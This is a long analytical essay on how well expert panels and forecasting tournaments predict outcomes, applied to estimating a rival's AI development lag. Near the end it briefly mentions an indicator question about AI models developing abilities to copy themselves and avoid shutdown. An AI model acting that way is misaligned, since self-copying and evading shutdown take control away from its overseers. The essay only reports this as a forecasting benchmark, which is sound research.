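Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the published experiments. Delphi outperformed the average of separate estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It outperformed ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. They found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures.

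If the methods were equally accurate and the studies independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The evidence that Delphi is more accurate than meetings is therefore weaker than the evidence that feedback improves accuracy, even though Delphi's inventors designed it largely to avoid the problems of meetings.

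Graefe and Armstrong (2010) further weakened the case against meetings in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They removed two papers that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical judgements, which left three wins, one loss and two ties. Scores like these also count a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and researchers may be less likely to publish experiments where their method made no difference.

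### How much the RAND groups improved

Dalkey ran his experiments in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked them things they wouldn't know but could estimate, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles for each, and answered again.

The group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. In each of the 11 groups, the median improved at least as often as it got worse. This consistency makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the improvement was small.

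Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, give the size of the gain. They measured a group's error as

*E* = |ln(median / true answer)|

so that an answer twice as high as the truth counts the same as one half as high. On one set of 160 questions, the average error fell from 1.04 to 1.00. An error of 1.04 means being wrong by a factor of 2.8, and an error of 1.00 by a factor of 2.7. In four series of experiments, the error of the ordinary Delphi groups fell by 4% to 5%.

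A gain of that size would hardly matter to a panel forecasting a rival's AI development. If the rival's true lag is eight months and the panel's first median is 12, reducing the error by 4% moves the median to about 11.8 months, a correction of about five days.

Dalkey also tested whether people improved just by thinking about the question again. One group answered again after a day without feedback, and its median got better on nine questions and worse on nine. A comparison group with feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. Another group without feedback improved on four and got worse on seven, but after it saw the group's answers, it improved on nine and got worse on five. Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone doesn't help. The numbers are small, however, and when the first group later received feedback, it improved on six questions and got worse on six.

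Adding participants' reasons to the feedback, which most organisers consider a large part of Delphi's value, didn't help either. In one experiment, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after people saw reasons. In another, a group that exchanged reasons improved no more than a group that didn't. Exchanging reasons may help experts more, since students guessing how many telephones Africa had in 1965 have few facts to share.

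Dalkey found that when a group's first median was very close to the truth, revising it in a second round moved it further away on average.

### Why the average moves towards the truth

If everyone moves towards the group's average by the same proportion, the average stays where it is. Suppose that expert *i* first answers *x*ᵢ, the average is *m*, and the expert then moves a share *w*ᵢ of the way towards *m*. The new average is

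*m* − Cov(*w*, *x*)

where the covariance measures whether people with high answers move more than people with low ones. If they do, the average falls, and if people with low answers move more, it rises. Revision makes the average more accurate when the people on the wrong side of it give way more than the people on the right side.

In the following example, five experts estimate a lag that is actually 12 months. In the second column, every expert moves halfway to the average of eight months. In the other two columns, one expert refuses to move and the rest move halfway.

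| | First answers | All move | Best-informed expert stays | Worst-informed expert stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Expert 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expert 4 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Expert 5 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| **Average** | **8.0** | **8.0** | **8.4** | **7.6** |
| **Error of the average** | **4.0** | **4.0** | **3.6** | **4.4** |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 24.0 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.6 |

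When all five experts revise their answers, the range narrows from 4–12 months to 6–10, but the average is still four months too low. The new range excludes the true lag of 12 months, so an official who saw only the revised answers would think the panel had ruled it out.

The results from Dalkey's students were more like the third column. He called those who kept their answers "holdouts" and those who changed them "swingers". The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate, so when the swingers moved towards the middle, the group's average moved towards the holdouts and usually towards the correct answer.

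That explains only part of the improvement. The whole group sometimes overtook the holdouts on questions where the holdouts began ahead, which could not have happened if the swingers had only moved towards the average. Dalkey found that among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. Seeing the other answers seems to have made some people reconsider what they knew, although the median influenced them far more than the truth did.

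Revising after discussion is more likely to improve accuracy when the people who know less are also less sure of themselves. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, found this in a study of 211 teams that held 969 face-to-face discussions about quantities such as distances, historical dates and share prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to improve their answers, but the results were mixed. In teams where confidence and knowledge didn't go together, members could end up following someone who was confident but wrong.

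### Why people can improve when the group doesn't

The last row of the table shows why two researchers can look at the same experiment and disagree about whether feedback helped. In the final column, the panel's average has become worse, but its members have on average become slightly more accurate. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the average + variance

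For the first answers in the table, the individuals' mean squared error is 24, which is the sum of the group average's squared error (16) and the variance of the answers (8). When everyone moves halfway to the average, the variance falls to 2 and the individuals' mean squared error falls to 18, but the average's squared error stays at 16.

This distinction led to a dispute over a Swiss experiment. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students, in groups of 12, questions about geography and crime statistics, and had them answer each question five times. Depending on the session, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing about the others' answers. Seeing this information made the answers less diverse and the students more confident, but it did not make the group more accurate. It could also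 leave the truth near the edge of the group's range, as in the example above. Farrell replied the same year, in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that the individual students had become more accurate. Both were right, so showing members the other answers helps someone who will consult only one of them, but does little for an organiser who will average the answers.

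Other experiments found that revising did improve the average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, put 1,360 people into groups and varied who could see whose answers. When influence was spread evenly, the group's average became more accurate, because people whose first answers were worse revised them more. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the average improved if that answer pulled it towards the truth and got worse if it pulled it away.

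*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence on the crowd's accuracy depended on how the first estimates were distributed as well as on how much influence a few people had. This helps explain why apparently similar experiments gave opposite results.

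In a Delphi exercise, the organiser's summary can have the same central influence, since every panelist reads it.

One way to limit the damage is to have several small groups discuss the question separately. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tried this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants first answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of first answers. Group members could correct each other's mistakes, and an error that spread through one discussion couldn't reach the other groups.

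An organiser with 20 experts could copy this design by running four panels of five and letting the panels see each other's answers only after all four had finished. That wouldn't help with errors that all 20 experts already shared.

### Delphi against meetings

Dalkey's own comparison with meetings used only ten graduate students, who split into two groups of five and answered half of the 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was closer on 13 questions and the meeting's on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 23 people answered, saw the group's figures and revised, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Revising after seeing the figures improved eight medians and worsened four, while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

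The most striking result in Delphi's favour came from Robert Campbell's doctoral research in the 1960s. He had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators for the next quarter. By Dalkey's account, the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators and the discussion groups on two. Delphi's critic Sackman called this a straw-man comparison. The discussion groups had no leader, had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, and had to state their estimates openly in every round. Campbell also didn't check whether extending the past trend would have beaten both kinds of group. Sackman cited another study in which face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi at estimating a complex software job.

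In a larger comparison, Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods, and gave them ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Two of the methods were Delphi and ordinary meetings. The third was nominal groups, whose members estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again. The fourth was prediction markets, in which participants buy and sell contracts whose price serves as the forecast. Eight specialists had predicted how the methods would rank, and none expected meetings to beat any other method.

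Overall, the four methods (meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets) didn't differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. Prediction markets never beat meetings and did worse on three questions. Delphi was also more accurate than the simple average of individual estimates, whereas nominal groups and markets improved little on that average.

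Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. This removed the main reason for talking, which is to learn what others know. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis that covers similar laboratory work, found markets especially useful when several group members had valid information. In its field experiment, markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts.

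Participants preferred the methods that let them talk. They rated meetings and nominal groups as highly cooperative and effective, and rated prediction markets worst. If two formats are about equally accurate, an agency that needs busy experts to return might reasonably choose the one they prefer.

### Tests of IDEA

In IDEA, as in a nominal group, experts estimate privately before and after a discussion, so the weak result for nominal groups is a reason for caution. Tests of IDEA itself, which used real forecasts, have been more favourable. Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the method performed well on geopolitical events compared with both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined whether discussion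 makes experts' judgements too similar. It found that judgements about geopolitical events became modestly less independent, but that better group accuracy made up for this.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 physical and biological outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. They scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The pooled group judgements almost always beat individual ones, as expected from averaging alone. But feedback and discussion improved the judgements further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

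That last benefit may be the most reliable. The second round of the IAPS workshop also let participants correct their answers to a question they had misread, though testing the questions beforehand might catch such mistakes with less effort.

People who helped develop IDEA carried out much of this work, so independent tests would be useful. A good test would randomly assign some panels to discuss and others to answer again without discussion, then compare their averages on the same questions.

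### Sackman's attack and the replies

Sackman's main charge was that the consensus Delphi produces is really conformity. He compared it with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room. The light seems to drift because the eye has no reference point. When people heard each other's estimates of how far it had moved, they soon settled on a similar distance, though the light hadn't moved. Sackman thought that a Delphi panel faced with a vague question about the future converged in much the same way.

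He also described an experiment from the 1930s in which Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. Of those who had no information, 5% answered between 30,000 and 40,000. When a different group saw the correct past figures, the latest being 35,100, 83% answered in that range. McGregor then gave the uninformed group figures five times too high, and 76% of its answers fell between 150,000 and 200,000. The false figures produced nearly as much agreement as the true ones, which shows that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when everyone has the same source. However, McGregor's subjects were reacting to supposed facts rather than to other people's guesses.

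Sackman doubted that the experts gave much thought to their answers, or that their expertise mattered. As a panelist in one exercise, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. He cited a study of future communication services in which 25 housewives gave nearly the same answers as 26 experts. The study couldn't show whether either group was accurate, because nobody yet knew which forecasts were right. An earlier study that scored predictions found that the better-informed half of its subjects got 56% right and the others 50%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

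Delphi's defenders replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt, in *Scientific inquiry or political critique?*, agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had blamed the method for its misuse. Joseph Coates, in *In defense of Delphi*, said that Sackman had missed the point, because the method was meant to help people reach considered judgements about policy, not to produce scientific knowledge.

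Goldschmidt's reply is fair, because a badly worded question would also spoil a survey or a meeting. But the reply doesn't answer the charge of conformity, which Dalkey's data largely support even for carefully run experiments. Coates defends Delphi but gives up the claim that it is accurate, so a government that accepts this defence shouldn't treat a Delphi forecast as more reliable than other forecasts. Delphi's inventors had made a similar shift. According to Dayé (2018), they came to regard it as a scientific method in its early years but later saw it as a tool.

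Rowe and Wright's tally of 12 wins to two counts against Sackman's broader conclusion that the method was probably unreliable, since that result is hard to explain if feedback has no effect. But they warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, notes that few studies had tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of those didn't fully describe their conditions.

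### Narrower ranges and false confidence

A panel's central estimate can improve while its estimate of its uncertainty gets worse. To test whether groups gained accuracy as quickly as agreement, Dalkey and Brown divided each group's error by the standard deviation of its answers. After feedback, this ratio rose on 29 of 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the error fell by only about 4%, the spread must have shrunk by nearly half. Dalkey and Brown called this disproportionate narrowing overconvergence.

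If organisers derive a range from how much the panelists disagree, feedback could make the panel slightly more accurate but badly overconfident. Suppose that, before feedback, the range contains the true answer 90% of the time. If the panel's typical error then falls by 4% and the range halves, it will contain the true answer only about 61% of the time, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution.

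Asking each expert for a range may still understate the uncertainty. Half of Dalkey and Brown's groups gave a low, middle and high estimate, with the low and high meant to have a 50% chance of containing the truth. The other half gave single numbers. In 66 of 80 comparisons, the typical personal range was narrower than the spread of the middle half of the other groups' single answers. When people disagree by more than their own stated uncertainty, many of their ranges must miss the truth. Giving three numbers also didn't make the groups' central estimates significantly more accurate.

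Feedback doesn't always narrow participants' individual ranges. The ranges hardly changed in the IAPS workshop, but nobody can tell whether they were the right width because there is no outcome to compare them with.

In the RAND forecasts, a wider spread in a group's first-round answers tended to go with a larger error. The correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for factual questions. Groups also tended to be more accurate on questions where their members rated their own knowledge highly, but selecting the members who rated themselves highest didn't improve the answers. An organiser should therefore give the official the first-round spread along with the final estimate, and treat a wide spread as a warning even if the experts later agreed.

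### From almanac questions to a secretive rival

Dalkey and Brown tested whether results from almanac questions would hold for future events. In May 1969, they asked 151 students to forecast population, economic and political statistics up to about six months ahead, and could later check the forecasts for 32 of the 40 questions. The table compares the effect of feedback on the group medians with its effect in earlier factual experiments.

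| | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Short-range forecasts | 35% | 54% | 11% |

Feedback was at least as useful for the forecasts, and when it changed the median, the new median was more accurate about three-quarters of the time. This suggests that feedback can help even when the answer isn't known yet. But the students were forecasting figures that would later be published, and no one was trying to deceive them.

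Improving accuracy through feedback depends on the more confident panelists tending to be more accurate, and a secretive rival can weaken that link. Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa usually knows it is a guess, but an analyst who has studied a rival's false production figures may feel well informed, hold firm, and draw less certain panelists towards the wrong answer. Among the American analysts taken in by Khrushchev's missile boasts, feedback could have brought estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

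In other ways, experts on a rival's AI may have more to gain from feedback than students do. One may understand chip factories, another Chinese budgets and a third the training of models, so each expert's reasons can contain facts the others lack. Feedback that gives only the median helps least in this case, because it shows that others disagree but not what they know. A fair experiment on such a panel would need to compare feedback with and without reasons, using questions about the rival whose answers outsiders could check within a few months.

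*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes what happened when researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had turned out to be over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Without knowing how accurate the first-round answers were, we can't tell whether feedback made the forecasts worse or corrected some of their optimism. An organiser who keeps every round's answers, with the reasons for each change, can check whether feedback improved accuracy once the outcomes are known.

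## Whether forecasters improve over months and years

If a panel revises its estimate of China's lag every quarter, its last estimate will probably be more accurate than its first, if only because less of the future is left to predict. It is harder to tell whether its members have also become better forecasters.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest body of evidence comes from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, in which five university groups competed to answer forecasting questions about world politics and economics. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them while they forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities, and on which topics.

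*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years and 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Volunteers could change their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

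In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to no training, about 45 minutes of training in building scenarios, or the same amount of training in probability. The probability course taught them to start from a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25.

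Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and the probability course helped more. People who saw the crowd's forecasts did better than those who saw none, and team members did better still. Participants were assigned to treatments at random, so these differences are good evidence of cause and effect.

The project's best-known result is weaker evidence about what makes forecasters improve. For the second year, the project took its 60 best performers, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. They beat everyone else by a wide margin. But the project didn't randomly assign half of the 60 to ordinary teams, so nobody can tell how much of their lead came from the skill they already had and how much from able teammates or a flattering title. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

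*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters did not fall back towards the average two years in a row, as they should have if their first-year scores had been mostly luck. The benefits of the elite teams may have hidden some falling back, but two other papers give evidence of lasting skill that doesn't have this problem. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 participants, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted accuracy.

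An organiser can therefore improve a panel by keeping its best members, even if none of them improves. The tournament is poor evidence on whether people learn from seeing their scores, because every forecaster saw their own. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues suggest that this feedback helped make their volunteers well calibrated, as it does weather forecasters and bridge players, but they had no comparison group that went without it.

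The experiments scored individuals rather than group averages, so some of the teams' advantage could come from members' forecasts converging. Convergence probably doesn't explain all of it, since team members also became better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

### Why later forecasts score better

The table gives average second-year scores for questions that were open for at least a month. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues add the squared errors for both possible outcomes of a question, so their Brier scores run from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

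| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone lowered their scores by 43% between the first week and the last, but much of that improvement comes from the passage of time. Training lowered the first-week scores of people working alone by only 9%.

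A question about a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea between 1 September and 31 December 2011 shows how. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was roughly how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods. Suppose that was right and that a clash was equally likely on any day. By 10 December, if nothing has happened, only 21 of the 122 days are left, and the chance is

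1 − 0.8^(21/122) ≈ 4%

On this scale, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of *p* has an expected score of 2*p*(1 − *p*). That score falls from 0.32 on 1 September to 0.07 on 10 December, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about China, South Korea or fishing between those dates.

On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the forecasting question this event decided, trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where a higher score is worse. The teams quite possibly did worse because they had been more diligent about lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached. On a single question, forecasters who update well can score worse than those who neglect their forecasts.

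Comparing forecasts of the same question made at the same time avoids this problem, and reading down a column of the table roughly does this. In these comparisons, working in teams appears to help throughout, but the benefit of training in the second year was statistically clear only in the middle weeks. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

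Forecasters' scores on the same question aren't fully comparable, because someone who first answers in the final week is scored only on days when the outcome is easier to predict. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates, and found that training and teamwork still helped. The adjusted comparison is less clean than the original experiment because training and teamwork can themselves change how often people update.

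A panel forecasting a rival's AI development could run a cleaner test. The organiser would recruit twice as many experts as needed and choose half of them at random to serve for the whole year. Each quarter, a few of the others would join to give a single forecast each, using the same evidence packet on the same day as the standing members. If the standing members forecast more accurately than the newcomers, their experience on the panel has helped.

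### Small and frequent updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 people working alone revised their forecasts on 481 questions over all four years of the tournament, in *Small steps to accuracy*. The average person made only two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points when updating.

The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question couldn't create a link between the two. They then divided people by how often and how far they moved:

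| Updating habit | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Atanasov and colleagues warn against telling experts to make small updates. People who did so were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were no more accurate than others when they first forecast on a question, but much more accurate by the end of it.

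A simulation supports the warning. The researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates by up to 30% made scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made scores 0.3% better. The forecasters were reacting slightly too little to news, but correcting for this would barely have improved their scores.

Training made forecasters' updates 12% smaller on average, which is the only finding about update size that comes from random assignment. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that these smaller updates account for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, but that estimate depends on statistical assumptions about causation, since nobody assigned update sizes at random.

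In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, a RAND analyst who had the best accuracy score in one of its small internal tournaments says that when news changes his estimate, he at first moves his forecast only a third of the way toward the new one. Instead of going from 20% to 80%, he might go to 40%. If he believes 80%, stating 40% adds a heavy penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 to his expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. If he has learned that his first reaction to news is usually too strong, then 80% isn't his considered belief and the smaller step makes sense. We can't tell from his good score which of these is the case.

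Forecasts can also be checked for pointless movement. If a forecaster uses evidence properly, the squared changes in the forecast, from the first one to the final outcome, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 20%, that average is 0.16. If the forecast goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, to 50% again and back to 20%, and the event doesn't happen, the total is 4 × 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.40. That could be an unlucky run of misleading news, but a forecaster who averages 0.40 over many such questions is reacting to noise. Atanasov and colleagues found that the tournament's forecasters moved too much on average by this kind of test, and that only those who made small updates moved about the right amount.

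The results on step size fit poorly with the finding that small adjustments to software's sales forecasts often made them less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues suggest this may be because people understand their own earlier reasoning better than a program's, and because sales staff may make small changes to look attentive. They also caution that their findings may not apply to subjects where news arrives in large jumps, such as drug trials. Forecasting a rival's AI development seems more like forecasting drug trials than forecasting most diplomacy, because a new model or a change in export rules can justify a large revision to a forecast in a day.

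### Four months of argument about AI

The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly short-term and had little to do with technology. The Forecasting Research Institute set harder questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI. They discussed the questions from June to October and could earn money by persuading others.

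Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. The specialists stayed more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger and colleagues think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were.

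Another explanation is that people ran out of time. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast. Others often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study in 2023 makes that explanation less convincing. The institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. Over eight weeks, they read, discussed the question in writing and held video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

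The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence was a response to news rather than to the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

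Experts on China's AI might be easier to persuade than people arguing about what will happen by 2100, since many of their disagreements concern facts such as chip output. But an organiser shouldn't assume that more weeks of discussion will lead a divided panel to agree.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Several concerned AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

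| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. A general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the errors aren't independent, and anyone who missed that trend was likely to get all four wrong.

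The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so their errors on AI weren't part of a general failure to expect technological change. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting faster progress in every field would have improved their AI forecasts but made their hydrogen forecasts worse.

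Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions suited the simple rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

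A panel on China's AI should be tested against the same sort of rule. If the measured lag is eight months, the organisers can record one forecast that it will stay at eight and another that extends its recent trend. A panel that can't beat those two forecasts isn't adding accuracy, though its reasoning may still be useful to officials.

The institute now also runs LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters to track how their opinions change. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The typical expert's forecasts had evidently remained too low despite four years of faster progress than experts expected. This doesn't prove that individuals failed to learn, because the panel's members aren't the same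 people who made forecasts in 2022.

Superforecasters may have adjusted more on at least one subject. In an institute survey about ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the test's human benchmark by 2028, against 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. These figures come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' work. Superforecasters had been the slowest group to expect progress in 2022, so the change is striking, but nobody will know for a while whether it reflects better judgement or overcorrection. The survey also concerned forecasting, a subject they know unusually well.

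Surveys of general AI progress are also indirect evidence about a rival. To learn how far China lags the United States, a repeated panel would have to ask panelists to estimate the lag directly, define it the same way each time, and record which changes in the estimates came from new measurements of Chinese models and which came from changes at the American frontier.

### A model that keeps changing

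The AI Futures Project is a useful case of forecasters rebuilding a model before the outcome is known, because it has publicly revised its dates several times. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027 for AGI when the group began writing the AI 2027 scenario. His median was 2028 when the scenario was published in April 2025. In November 2025 he said "around 2030", because events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

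At the end of 2025, the group replaced the model behind its timelines. The new model put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. In the spring of 2026, the dates moved earlier again when the group adopted a faster trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can handle and Kokotajlo lowered one of his requirements.

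Critics had found problems in the original model's structure. In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected to a curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first:

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*

If the first doubling takes six months, the curve reaches infinity after five years, whether AI can now handle tasks of one minute or one hour. Today's measured ability therefore has almost no influence on when the curve shoots upwards, though it ought to matter a great deal. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, accepted some of titotal's corrections. The group still defended the idea that doublings get faster, arguing that an AI able to do month-long tasks may need few new skills to do year-long ones.

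Early in 2026, the group also graded its own scenario, AI 2027. It found that the measurable quantities had moved at about two-thirds of the pace predicted for 2025, while most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule. At that pace, developments that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would come around the middle of 2029. The group deserves credit for publishing predictions specific enough to grade and then grading them. But the people who made the predictions did the grading, and one year of closely related trends is a small sample.

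It is hard to tell whether the changing dates show learning or noise. If an event is equally likely in every month until it happens, its median date automatically moves one month later with each month that passes without it. That could account for about seven months of Kokotajlo's move between April and November 2025, but not for the rest. The later reversal doesn't prove that the changes were noise, because a forecaster who responds properly to evidence should sometimes reverse a revision. A handful of revisions to one unsettled date is far too few for the test of excess movement described earlier.

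When the owners of a published model revise it, I think they should also run the old version on the new data. Suppose the old model originally predicted AGI in 2030, predicts 2029 with the latest data, and the revised model predicts 2032. The new data moved the date one year earlier, and the revision moved it three years later. If both versions also predict next year's test scores, the owners can find out fairly soon whether the revision improved those predictions, even if AGI is still far off.

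### When the answers take years

Learning from scores requires many settled questions. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score is truly 0.03 better than another's, and the difference between them on a single question typically varies by 0.2 either way. Over *n* questions, the typical error in the measured difference is 0.2/√*n*. An organiser would need about 180 questions to reduce that error to half the real difference, which is roughly the minimum for telling the two forecasters apart.

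Finding out whether forecasters improve takes about two years with 100 questions a year that settle in three months. With 20 questions a year that settle after five years, it takes 14 years, nine to ask the questions and five more for the last ones to settle. By then, the experts will have changed jobs and the technology will be different. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament settles in 2030.

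One proposed remedy is to score forecasts of short-term indicators instead. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would settle by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

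To show how informative its better indicators were, the institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of an indicator happening at 20%. The participant would lower the forecast of catastrophe to 6.2% if the indicator happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would improve the participant's expected Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, from 0.188 to 0.179, again by about 5%.

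Accuracy on short-range questions didn't help identify whose long-range views to trust, either. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's forecasts of risk by 2100. Indicators should work better for forecasting how far a rival will lag in two years, because next year's chip imports and model scores are much closer to the outcome. That expectation is reasonable but needs testing on forecasts of the lag that have resolved.

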